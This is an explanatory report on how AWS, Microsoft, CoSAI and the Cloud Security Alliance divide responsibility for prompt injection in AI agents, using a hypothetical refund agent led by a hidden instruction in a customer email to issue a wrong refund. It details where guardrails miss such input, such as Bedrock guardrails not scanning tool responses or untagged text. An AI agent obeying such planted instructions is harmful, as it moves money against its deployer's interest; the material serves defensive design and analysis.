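# Cloud provider guardrails for AI agents and the division of responsibility between provider and deployer

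## How cloud responsibility is divided, and what an agent adds

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet instead of owning them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, three of the largest providers, now also rent out language models and tools for building agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other software. Outside text can steer an agent into a wrong action, so these companies also sell guardrail services, which scan the text going into and out of a model or agent and can flag or block it. A business that uses an agent (the deployer) therefore relies partly on its own controls and partly on the provider's, and the rules for dividing that work predate agents.

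### The line between provider and customer

A shared responsibility model is a cloud provider's published statement of which security tasks are its own and which are the customer's. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever it puts there. The division depends on what the customer rents. The usual names for the rental options come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

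In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents a bare machine. A retailer that runs its web shop on EC2, Amazon's machine-rental service, has to install the operating system's security updates, maintain the shop software and configure the firewall. AWS secures the physical computer and the software that divides it among customers.

With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer supplies a program and the provider runs it. The retailer might upload its own order-tracking application. It would no longer manage the operating system, but it would still be responsible for the application's bugs. Amazon's managed database, DynamoDB, divides the work similarly. AWS maintains the underlying system, and the customer chooses the encryption options and sets who may read the data.

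Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application, and Mell and Grance give web-based email as an example. The customer controls little beyond a few settings, but Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* lists four things the customer is responsible for under every type of service: data, endpoints (the laptops and phones that connect), accounts, and access management. If a former employee's mailbox login still works a year after they leave, the customer is at fault, even though the provider runs the whole mail system.

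In the cloud, whoever can change a component is responsible for securing it. Provider and customer share some tasks, such as patching, but each patches its own layer, and an investigator can usually tell which layer had the vulnerability. An agent fits this scheme less well because its behaviour depends on the text it receives as well as its code and settings, and much of that text comes from people who are neither provider nor customer.

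### One email through a refund agent

NIST's (2025) classification of attacks on AI systems describes an agent as a loop in which software takes the model's output, uses it to perform a step of the task, and returns the result to the model as further input. Suppose the retailer builds a support agent on a provider's platform, with one tool for reading customers' emails, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked.

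1. The retailer's software starts the run with a request to handle the next message in the inbox. This is the *user input*.
2. The model produces a request to the mail tool, a *tool call*, and the text of the email comes back as a *tool response*.
3. A second tool call goes to the order database with the order number from the email. The response confirms the kettle, the price and the delivery date.
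4. A third tool call instructs the payment system to refund £40. The payment system answers that the money has gone.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, the *final output*.

The four terms in italics are Microsoft's intervention points for agents on Foundry, its platform for building them. An intervention point is a place in an agent's run where a guardrail can scan. OpenAI's guide for agent developers describes similar checkpoints and adds a pause for human approval before side effects such as cancellations.

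A guardrail that scans only the user input and the final output was enough for a chatbot, but in this design it never examines the customer's email, which arrives as a tool response. It also examines the reply only after the refund has been issued. The deployer's design determines which checkpoint the email goes through. If the retailer's software had pasted the email into the opening request, the guardrail would have scanned it as user input.

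### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A prompt injection is an attempt to override a model's instructions with text. In the direct form, as NIST defines it, the attacker is the system's main user and adds instructions that compete with the more trusted ones from the application's designer. In the indirect form, a third party plants the instructions in material the system will take in later, such as a web page or document. Microsoft's *Prompt shields content filtering* calls these two forms "user prompt attacks" and "document attacks".

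An indirect injection against the refund agent would be an email containing an instruction, perhaps invisible to a human reader, to refund an order that had nothing wrong with it. The sender needs only the retailer's support address, not access to its systems. The retailer would bear the loss, which fits NIST's remark that many indirect attacks harm the system's own user. If the same person typed the same instruction into a support chat window, it would be a direct injection.

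Both forms work because a language model takes in the designer's instructions, the user's request and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process the whole sequence, with no hard boundary between its parts. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there are no data or instructions, only the next token to predict.

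SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a web form, and the database executes it. NIST calls the flaw underlying prompt injection similar. AWS's *Safeguard your generative AI workloads from prompt injections* goes further and likens prompt templates, which confine the user's text to a marked slot, to parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection. David C considers this comparison dangerous. He seems to be right, because a parameterised query makes it impossible for the database to execute what the user typed, while marking part of a prompt as data only makes the model less likely to act on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good practice but not a hard security boundary.

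There is a mathematical version of the point. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, considered a test that must tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally common, the lowest error rate that any such test can reach is

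½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations lie. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible test still errs 5% of the time. For single tokens overlap is certain, because the word "refund" starts out as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where context alters each token's representation, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap instead of deriving it. From this and two further steps they proved that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention. The theorem sets no figure on how often prevention fails, and a well-trained model might fail rarely. It also exempts systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

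Models confuse data with instructions even when nobody is attacking. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ordinary tasks, such as translating a text, with three harmless notes left in each text. The notes were of the kind that editors and software leave behind, such as "output as JSON". A model passed only if it did the task properly and ignored all three notes. In the Qwen3 family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from about 66% for the smallest model to 37.6% for the largest. Reasoning helped the largest models, and extra training raised scores by up to 15.5%. None of the leading commercial models tested was fully robust. They included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

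### How a guardrail reaches a verdict

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) sorts defences against injection into three families. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in data. They can design the system so that untrusted text never reaches the component that plans actions. Or they can place a detector in front of the model, which is the easiest option to adopt because neither the model nor the agent has to change. Most guardrail services take this last approach.

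The core of such a service is a classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model that scores how strongly a text resembles what it was trained to find, often from 0 to 1. The service compares this score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a text that scores 0.7 counts as an attack and one that scores 0.3 does not. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) stresses that ranking texts by risk is a different problem from deciding which ones to block without stopping too much legitimate traffic. When the service detects an attack, it can either block the text or annotate it, which means recording the detection and letting the text pass. If the retailer's guardrail only annotates, it logs a bad email but doesn't stop the refund.

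A classifier's protection depends as much on what it was trained to detect as on its threshold. A content filter detects harmful subject matter. Microsoft's filter grades hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence by severity, and the customer sets the grade at which flagging begins. A prompt-attack detector identifies attempts to override instructions. The malicious email to the refund agent may be polite and contain no harmful subject matter, so a deployer who has switched on only content filters has almost no protection against it.

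Both kinds of classifier are separate from the model's own training to refuse. Developers aim much of that training at requests for harmful material, so it is less likely to catch a wrong refund, which looks much like the refunds the agent is supposed to issue. A deployer also should not count the classifier and the model's training as two independent chances to stop an attack, since NIST warns that detection systems may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

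### Two kinds of error

A detector can flag harmless text (a false positive) or miss an attack (a false negative). Lowering the score threshold for flagging text catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the detector scores every attack higher than every harmless text.

Liu measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed injections in fifteen detectors, using the data that tools return to agents in two sets of simulated tasks. All fifteen were downloadable models, not the cloud providers' own services. One detector, PIGuard, gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated" a score of 1.00, the top of the scale. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless tool responses in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Because a single flag stops a task, it would have stopped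 59.8% of tasks. With the threshold raised to hold false positives to 1%, it caught 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, but 95.1% in BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

Liu attributes the gap to the form of the training data, since PIGuard was trained on texts from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on agent data, was trained on agent-style inputs. It caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate, and all of those in simulated retail customer service, the study's closest setting to the refund agent. These figures are upper bounds because the attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to the detector.

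Suppose a retailer receives 100,000 emails and one in a thousand carries an injection. A detector with that 82.2% detection rate would catch 82 of the 100 attacks and miss 18. It would also flag 999 harmless emails, so only about one in thirteen flagged emails would be an attack. The retailer must then pay people to read the flagged emails, leave about a thousand genuine customers without an answer, or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

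For some texts, no acceptable threshold may exist. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors and tried every threshold on each. They wanted an F1 score of at least 0.95 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct) and at most 10% false positives on harmless prompts about security-related subjects. No threshold on any detector met both targets, and the best still flagged about 23% of the harmless prompts. They chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so ordinary customer email should be flagged less often. But harmless email can also contain the wording of an attack, such as "please ignore my last message and cancel the order."

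### Whose control failed?

A deployer can also limit the damage from a successful injection with permission rules, which are fixed rules, enforced outside the model, on which actions an agent may take. For example, the payment system might accept a refund only for an order placed by the sender of the email, and never for more than the order's price. AWS advises customers not to rely on guardrails alone, and recommends access rights that contain the damage when an injection succeeds. David C cites a stricter principle, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The refund agent violates this principle because it reads email from strangers and can move money.

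Suppose a hidden instruction in an email leads the agent to issue a wrong refund. The model followed text that it should have treated as data. The provider's classifier may have scored the email too low, or the retailer may have set the threshold too high or never switched on scanning of tool responses. The payment system carried out the refund because no permission rule forbade it. It is unclear whose control failed. Microsoft counts mitigating prompt injection among the customer's tasks, but the customer cannot retrain the provider's classifier, and the provider did not give the agent its power to issue refunds.

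## Who is made responsible for prompt injection in four published models

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, describes how companies tend to argue after a prompt injection. The model's developer blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the team that built the application blames the limits of the model. A responsibility model should settle this argument before the incident. Amazon, Microsoft, CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, have each published one, and they differ on who would be responsible for the retailer's wrong £40 refund.

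If the retailer wrote the refund agent itself, using a provider's platform and a model that another company trained, the retailer is both the application's developer and its deployer.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In *Prompt injection security*, a page of the user guide to Bedrock (Amazon's service for renting models and building agents), AWS takes responsibility for the data centres, the network and the Bedrock service itself, but says responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". CoSAI notes that AWS had published no responsibility model specifically for AI by May 2026, and the Bedrock page applies the company's general one. Under that model, the retailer is responsible for the refund unless someone broke into Bedrock.

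AWS supports its position by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. It secures the engines of the managed databases it rents out, but customers have to prevent SQL injection in the applications they connect to those databases. AWS regards prompt injection as a problem that also arises in the application. The comparison holds only if the rented component is sound, the customer's code creates the vulnerability, and the customer can remove it.

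All of this holds for SQL injection. If the retailer's website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, the retailer can fix the flaw with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database already supported this separation and the retailer failed to use it, so it is fair to hold the retailer responsible.

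A language model has no such separation, so the retailer has no second channel for sending the email purely as data. The weakness is therefore in the rented model, and the retailer's code exposes it.

The remedies for SQL injection carry over poorly to prompt injection, as AWS's own advice shows. AWS tells Bedrock customers to use parameterised queries and avoid string concatenation (joining pieces of text). If the agent looks up orders in an SQL database, a parameterised query will stop a malicious order number from altering the command, but it won't stop the model from requesting a refund. Any prompt that contains a customer's email is also a concatenation. AWS also recommends removing or escaping special characters, but a request for a refund may have none. David C is wary of filters for known bad phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

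For agents, AWS suggests first prompting a model to check whether the user's input is safe to process. That check would miss the malicious email, because the email reaches the refund agent as a tool response.

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) recalls that David C's employer, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had itself suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C now sees a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate it as thoroughly as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges for the outsider's benefit, as the sender of the email does with the refund agent. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but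 David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of such an attack. A business that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he argues, may be using the model for the wrong job.

The history of SQL injection doesn't entirely support Amazon's position either. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches then led to better defaults and approaches that have made the flaw rare on websites. Defaults come largely from the suppliers of programming tools, so customers did not solve even this problem alone.

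The comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection matters mainly for deciding who is to blame. A company that suffers an SQL injection today has very probably failed to apply a known fix, whereas a retailer could follow all of AWS's advice on prompt injection and still pay the wrong refund.

### What only the customer can decide

Much of Amazon's conclusion would hold without the comparison, because no provider can know which refunds are wrong. A request for £40 is legitimate if the kettle arrived cracked, and the retailer and its customer have the evidence for that. The retailer also decided to let the agent pay refunds without a person approving them.

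David C's advice also leaves most of the work to whoever designs the agent. He wants designers to put more effort into fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model. He also wants them to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) similarly recommends that each agent have its own identity, a named owner and a stated purpose, with access only to approved tools and the data it needs. Extra privileges should last only as long as the workflow that requires them, so the refund agent could issue payments only while handling one complaint. The Cloud Security Alliance discusses a support agent that disclosed data after an injection. If the agent's credential had allowed only a single lookup and expired when the pilot project ended,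 the same attack would have produced an unusual log entry instead of a data leak.

According to Microsoft, most agents now in use rely on either a warning in the system prompt (the designer's standing instructions to the model) or an improvised list of what to allow, and both can fail silently. Microsoft has therefore added FIDES, the Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for programming agents. FIDES is close to a parameterised query for an agent's actions. It labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and adds a second label for confidentiality. Software outside the model can use these labels to enforce a fixed rule, such as blocking payments once untrusted text has entered the run.

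That rule would be too strict for the refund agent, which would never pay a refund because every complaint is an untrusted email. The retailer would have to pass each case to an employee or write an exception, perhaps for refunds to the card that paid for the order. Microsoft can supply the mechanism but cannot write that exception for the retailer. A dependable control therefore exists for some actions, though the model remains as easy to confuse as before.

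The reply therefore justifies making the customer responsible for what the agent is permitted to do. It is a weaker reason to make the customer responsible for how often the model follows instructions in a stranger's email, or how often a guardrail misses such an email, because the retailer can only choose among the models and settings its suppliers offer. Permission rules also don't prevent every loss. If the payment system accepts refunds only for the sender's own orders, a sender whose kettle arrived intact can still use an injection to get £40 back. Because the agent works without supervision, it may repeat the error many times before anyone notices. In *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*, Microsoft warns that mistakes propagate faster when an agent acts on its own.

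### Responsibility by task

In its published model for AI, Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers and generally assigns security responsibility to whoever performs the tasks in each. The *platform* layer runs the AI model and needs a safety system that filters harmful instructions from inputs and harmful content from outputs. The *application* layer is the program around the AI model, including its plugins and data connections. It needs its own safety system to inspect the content going to the AI model and the traffic with those plugins and connections. The *usage* layer covers accounts, access rights, acceptable-use policies and user education.

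The malicious email would pass through both safety systems. The retailer's mail tool is a data connection, so inspecting what it returns is a task for the application layer. The platform layer is responsible for filtering what then reaches the model.

The type of service the retailer rents determines who performs each task. Microsoft counts agents built on Azure AI Foundry as platform as a service, and agents assembled in Copilot Studio, a tool that requires little or no programming, as software as a service. With platform as a service, Microsoft expects the customer to secure its custom application and the way people use it. The retailer would be responsible for the application's safety system and Microsoft for the platform's. With software as a service, the customer still manages how people use the service and secures its data, but Microsoft is mostly responsible for the application itself.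 Microsoft advises organisations to begin with software as a service because it leaves them the least to secure.

The type of cloud service a company rents is an imperfect guide to who is responsible for an agent. If the retailer had built the refund agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft would be responsible for more of the application layer. But the retailer would still have chosen to connect the payment system, which is what made the injection expensive.

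In *AI security best practices*, Microsoft refers customers to its separate "AI agent shared responsibility model" for the division of security work on autonomous agents. The page also advises customers to have a person approve high-risk operations, such as sending data outside the company. A retailer might well put refunds above a certain sum in this category.

Microsoft's advice to programmers is more specific about the email. It describes agent security as a responsibility shared between Agent Framework and application developers. The toolkit provides the building blocks, while developers have to validate inputs, secure the flow of data and configure the tools. Microsoft lists function tools among the components through which data flows, so the retailer should have checked the email when the mail tool returned it. Agent Framework is software and cannot be held responsible for the refund.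 For an agent built this way, the retailer has roughly the same responsibility as under Amazon's model, except that Microsoft accepts a filtering task of its own at the platform layer. Microsoft does not specify how many attacks that filter may miss before it counts as a failure.

### One accountable party per component

Under Microsoft's scheme, two parties can be responsible for scanning the same email. CoSAI wants to prevent such overlaps. It extends earlier three-layer models, including Microsoft's, to five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It then breaks an AI system into components, each with "exactly one accountable party", though elsewhere it states the rule per activity. Its charts follow a common management convention in which the *accountable* party answers for a result, the *responsible* party does the work, and others support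 them.

CoSAI's own example puts the rule to the test. A prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI names four accountable parties:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider is accountable for protections in the infrastructure, such as the isolation of one customer's processes from another's.
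- The application developer is accountable for guardrails, input validation and controls on data access.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could access, and having procedures for incidents.

This doesn't break the rule, because each party is accountable for different components. CoSAI wants investigators to ask which layer's controls failed and who must repair them, rather than whose fault the incident was. That is a sensible way to organise repairs, but it doesn't settle which of the four parties should bear the retailer's single £40 loss.

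Some of the components are also hard to tell apart. If the chatbot could read a table it never needed, the developer has failed to control access and the deploying organisation has failed to define it, which is nearly the same failure. Another defect is that the model provider is permanently accountable for a weakness it can reduce and document but not remove, because no current model enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

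CoSAI conflicts most directly with Amazon's position on tools. It gives providers of agent platforms and frameworks the primary responsibility for "safety controls around tool execution" and gives the application developer only a supporting one. The wrong refund went out through a tool call, so the platform's provider would be primarily responsible for the controls around that call. For an agent built with Bedrock's own agent tools, that provider would presumably be Amazon.

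A good argument for this assignment is that the platform runs the loop in which the model requests a tool and receives the result, so its provider can build one checkpoint for all customers and switch it on by default. But the provider doesn't know which refunds are legitimate. A natural division is for the provider to supply a mechanism that can stop a tool call and the retailer to supply the rule for when to stop it. CoSAI's appendix comes close to this division. In it, agentic providers (its term for suppliers of agent platforms) implement "agent permission frameworks", developers implement access boundaries, and organisations define business rules.

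In a chart in the same appendix, however, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for application safety systems, plugins and data connections, and gives the agentic provider a supporting role. The retailer and its provider could therefore each cite CoSAI to argue that the other was mainly responsible for the payment tool.

In CoSAI's chatbot example, the application developer is accountable for application-level guardrails. But in another chart, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and the user's organisation responsible for carrying it out. The cloud provider, which often sells the filter, has only a supporting role.

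CoSAI explains the chatbot example with another chart, which divides accountability by type of prompt. On a rented platform, the customer is accountable for user input and the system prompt. Accountability for retrieved documents is "shared". The agentic provider is accountable for the prompts that govern planning, tool calls and multi-step work, and the model provider for the model's built-in safety prompts.

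The chart has no row for tool responses, and the malicious email arrived as one. If the email counts as a retrieved document, accountability is shared, contrary to the rule. If it counts as part of a tool-calling prompt, the agentic provider is accountable. If the retailer's software had pasted the email into the opening request, it would have been user input, and the retailer would be accountable. Accountability for the same email can thus be assigned in three ways, and a detail of the retailer's code may decide which applies. The matter is simpler only if the retailer rents bare machines and builds everything else, because it is then accountable for every type of prompt except the model's built-in safety prompts.

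CoSAI also varies accountability with the agent's freedom to act, on a scale from L0 to L5. If an employee approves each refund (L2) or actively monitors the agent (L3), the application developer, here the retailer, is accountable for the agent's behaviour. If people intervene only in exceptional cases (L4), the developer shares that accountability with the agentic provider, which is another departure from having a single accountable party.

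Oddly, on this scale the retailer would begin to share accountability with the provider if it removed the employee who approves refunds. It could do so without asking the provider, because CoSAI leaves organisations to classify their own agents. CoSAI still holds the deploying organisation accountable for the agent's boundaries and the means of intervening. At L5, where people review the agent's decisions only afterwards, it also advises organisations to require accountability clauses in their contracts with agentic providers.

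### An owner for every action

The Cloud Security Alliance separates accountability for what an agent does from responsibility for individual safeguards. Its AI Controls Matrix lists 247 control objectives (statements of what a safeguard should achieve) and distributes them among five roles in the supply chain: the cloud service provider, the model provider, the orchestrated service provider (roughly, the supplier of software that coordinates models and tools), the application provider and the AI customer.

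The Alliance designed this matrix for AI services in general. It concluded that the five roles alone could not determine who is responsible when agents act on their own, keep memories, pass work to sub-agents and use other organisations' tools. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) maps the controls onto a ten-layer description of an agent system and identifies responsibility gaps specific to agents. It also introduces the Agent Owner, an entity with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions".

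The retailer is the obvious owner of the refund agent, since it deployed the agent and connected it to the payment system. It would be accountable for the wrong refund even if the provider's guardrail had scored the email far too low. This accountability is non-delegable, so the retailer would keep it even if it hired another firm to run the agent or let the agent hand payments to a sub-agent.

This is clearer than CoSAI's rule because anyone harmed by the agent knows which company to approach, and the retailer and its suppliers can work out afterwards which safeguard failed. An owner in this sense differs from the named owner that Microsoft recommends for each agent. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants organisations to record a named owner when they create an agent, so that someone is accountable before an incident occurs. Such a record helps the retailer find the right employee quickly,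 but it does not determine how responsibility is divided between the retailer and its suppliers.

The drawback of a single owner is that it is responsible for components it can neither inspect nor repair. If a provider's classifier misses most hidden instructions, the retailer is held responsible for the misses, and the provider suffers only if customers leave. Customers can hardly switch to a better classifier unless someone publishes comparable detection rates. CoSAI suggests that customers require at least an independent audit report, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on incident response from a cloud provider, but its list does not include a detection rate for guardrails.

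Even so, the owner can decline to connect the payment tool until it has that evidence. Holding the owner responsible for every refund gives it a strong reason to wait, and this seems to me the best argument for the Alliance's position.

### What the documents can enforce

None of the four documents binds anyone by itself. CoSAI states that its framework assigns accountability but leaves enforcement, liability and compensation to regulation, contracts and internal policy. It advises organisations to write the consequences of failure into their agreements with suppliers. A retailer could not make Amazon pay for the refund merely because CoSAI gives platform providers the primary responsibility for tool controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's model is also guidance, and a cloud provider may divide the work differently.

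Amazon's and Microsoft's models are documentation for their own products, and a customer's legal duties come from its contract and the law. But these two models probably have more practical effect than the other two models, because Amazon and Microsoft decide which controls to build, which to turn on by default and which failures to fix. As long as Amazon regards preventing prompt injection as the customer's job, a retailer has little reason to expect Amazon to treat one missed injection in an email as a defect in Bedrock.

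For a refund agent that the retailer built on a rented platform, the four answers are:

| Source | How it divides responsibility | Who answers for the wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | AWS secures the infrastructure and Bedrock; the customer secures the application | The retailer |
| Microsoft | Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security | Mainly the retailer; Microsoft for the platform's own filter |
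| CoSAI | One accountable party for each component or activity | Several parties, with the agent platform's provider primarily responsible for controls on the refund tool |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Five roles divide the controls; an Agent Owner is accountable for every action | The retailer, as the likely Agent Owner |

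## Amazon Bedrock: checks at the model, at the tool and at the gateway

Amazon regards preventing prompt injection as the customer's task, but sells tools to help with it. A retailer that runs its refund agent on Bedrock can scan text as it enters and leaves the model, as the agent uses its tools, or at a gateway between the agent and those tools. The setup that takes the least effort does not scan the malicious email. At the gateway, the retailer can also set permission rules, which don't depend on detecting an attack.

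### A guardrail on the model call

Customers of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails service build a guardrail by choosing filters, then name it in their requests to a model. Content filters check for hate, insults, sexual material, violence and misconduct. Other filters check for topics the customer has described, particular words, sensitive information such as email addresses, or harmful images. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the filters check the input in parallel. If one of them blocks it, Bedrock returns a prepared message and discards the model's answer. Otherwise, the filters then check the answer. AWS automatically updates the models behind the filters, so a guardrail's behaviour can change even if the customer hasn't edited it. AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

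Bedrock Guardrails also includes a prompt-attack detector. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three kinds of attack it detects: prompt injections, jailbreaks (attempts to get harmful material out of the model) and prompt leakage (attempts to extract the developer's instructions). Detecting leakage requires the Standard tier. The customer sets the detector's strength to none, low, medium or high, and chooses whether it blocks attacks or only reports them. AWS defines all three attacks as *user* prompts, so a stranger's email can count as an attack only if the retailer's software presents it as user input.

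The software does this with input tags. A developer's instruction such as "You are a polite banking assistant" has the same form as an attack that gives the model a new role, so the detector cannot distinguish them by wording alone. An application that calls a model through InvokeModel, one of Bedrock's interfaces, therefore has to put tags around the text that comes from users. The detector scans only the text between the tags. Without tags, the other filters scan the whole prompt but the prompt-attack detector does not run, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. A retailer could set the detector to high, forget the tags and have no detection of injections.

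Developers can also exempt text from scanning by leaving it untagged. AWS suggests doing this for search results from trusted sources, which saves time and money. A customer's email is not a trusted source, and AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a guide to indirect injection, advises developers to tag any prompt that incorporates outside data. The developer has to decide which sources to trust, and the guardrail cannot correct a wrong decision. The developer also cannot test the tags in Bedrock's web console, because AWS offers partial scanning only through its software development kit.

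Converse, another interface, takes a list of separate messages, which the detector scans without tags. But it has a larger gap when the application uses tools, because no filter evaluates the results that tools return, the tools' descriptions, or the arguments that the model writes for a tool call. The guardrail does evaluate prompts and the model's written responses, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. Developers can also mark passages for scanning, much as with tags, and the guardrail then skips nearly everything left unmarked.

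Bedrock's ready-made agents have the same gap. The retailer attaches a guardrail when it creates or updates the agent. The guardrail scans the user's input and the agent's final answer, but AWS states that tool inputs and outputs do not pass through it.

For the refund agent, the guardrail therefore scans neither the malicious email, which arrives as a tool response, nor the model's request for the £40 refund, so even a perfect classifier would miss both.

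AWS is open about this. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a post on the company's security blog, lists four exposures for customers who rely on guardrails at the model alone:

- Nothing checks the parameters of a tool call between the model's decision and the tool's execution. An agent could pass personal data to a tool that should not receive it.
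- External data enters without validation and can influence the agent before a guardrail has evaluated it, as the malicious email does.
- The agent may treat inaccurate or misleading content as authoritative. AWS mentions skewed recommendations on loans, health care and legal questions.
- Where several agents work together, one can pass bad data to the next, because the guardrail at each model does not inspect what moves between agents through their tools.

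Misleading content is the hardest of these for any scanner to detect. If a customer falsely writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the message reads the same as a true complaint and contains no attempt to override an instruction.

AWS's design guidance treats the gap as the customer's mistake. *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* lists scanning user input but not tool outputs as a common "anti-pattern", and describes retrieved outside content as the surface that customers most often miss. A Bedrock agent protected only by an attached guardrail fits that description, so the retailer could follow the instructions for attaching a guardrail and still end up with a design that AWS advises against.

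### Three checkpoints in the agent's own code

The remedy in the security blog post is code that the customer adds to the agent. It uses Strands Agents, an AWS toolkit for programming agents, which can run a function of the customer's (a hook) automatically at fixed moments. Each hook sends text to ApplyGuardrail, an interface that runs a guardrail without calling a model. AWS proposes three checkpoints:

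1. *Inbound data.* Before the model runs, a hook scans what is about to reach it and blocks the request if the content violates the retailer's policies.
2. *Tool calls.* After the model has chosen a tool, a hook scans the parameters and can cancel the call before anything happens in the outside world.
3. *Tool results.* When the tool has answered, a hook scans the answer and can replace it with a notice that the guardrail blocked it.

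AWS supplies sample code, but the retailer has to adapt and maintain it. AWS intends the inbound checkpoint to cover user input, data from other agents and retrieved documents, yet the sample hook scans only the text of the latest user message. The hook for tool calls scans only text parameters, so it skips a refund amount sent as a number. The hook for tool results submits them to the guardrail as *output*, but the settings that AWS documents for the prompt-attack detector apply to *input*. A retailer that copied the sample unchanged would therefore probably scan the email for hate speech but not for injection. To detect injection, it would have to submit the email as input.

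With that change, a guardrail scans the email for an attack, and the hidden instruction never reaches the model if the detector flags it. If the detector misses it, the other two checkpoints are unlikely to help, because the opening request was harmless and the refund call contains an order number and an amount, just as a legitimate one would. Even the best detector in Liu's test missed nearly a fifth of the injections in one set of tasks, and AWS's description of its own detector includes no comparable figure.

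AWS suggests lighter checks for tool calls, such as testing whether a parameter has the right format or is on an approved list. For the refund tool, a fixed limit on the amount would be more useful than a classifier, because the number 40 contains nothing suspicious to detect.

The retailer can also limit the agent to actions planned in advance. In a design called plan-verify-execute, for which AWS provides sample code, the model writes a plan before it reads any outside data, and the software refuses any action that is not in the plan. In AWS's example, this prevents an email from making the agent delete the whole inbox. But the refund agent's plan would have to include a refund from the start, so an email could still influence whether the agent pays and how much.

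Checkpoints need continuing work. When a customer calls ApplyGuardrail directly, the results do not automatically reach CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, so the customer has to build the logging. AWS also warns that vaguely described topics produce false positives, which lead teams to weaken guardrails or switch them off. It offers a sample program that repeatedly rewrites a guardrail's settings until the guardrail reaches a target accuracy on labelled examples, and suggests rerunning it every month or quarter. The retailer would have to collect and label those examples.

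In June 2026 AWS introduced InvokeGuardrailChecks, a more flexible interface for agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that the interface returns numerical scores and never blocks anything itself. The customer chooses the checks for each step, sets the thresholds and decides whether to block, pass, retry or log. The retailer can therefore be stricter with an incoming email than with an outgoing reply. The retailer will also find it harder to blame AWS for a missed attack, because it chose the score at which its software would act.

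### Permission rules at the gateway

Hooks are part of the agent's program, so every team that builds an agent has to install them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* says that checks scattered across agent and tool code are difficult to audit. Its alternative is a gateway in AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway, and a policy engine checks each call against the customer's rules before the gateway forwards it.

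The customer writes these rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for specifying who may do what. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule for a refund tool that permits a refund if the signed-in user is John and the amount is below $500. The rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who is acting, with which tool, through which gateway) and a condition (here, the user's name and the amount).

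Suppose the retailer writes a similar rule with a limit of £500, and a hidden instruction makes the refund agent ask for £900.

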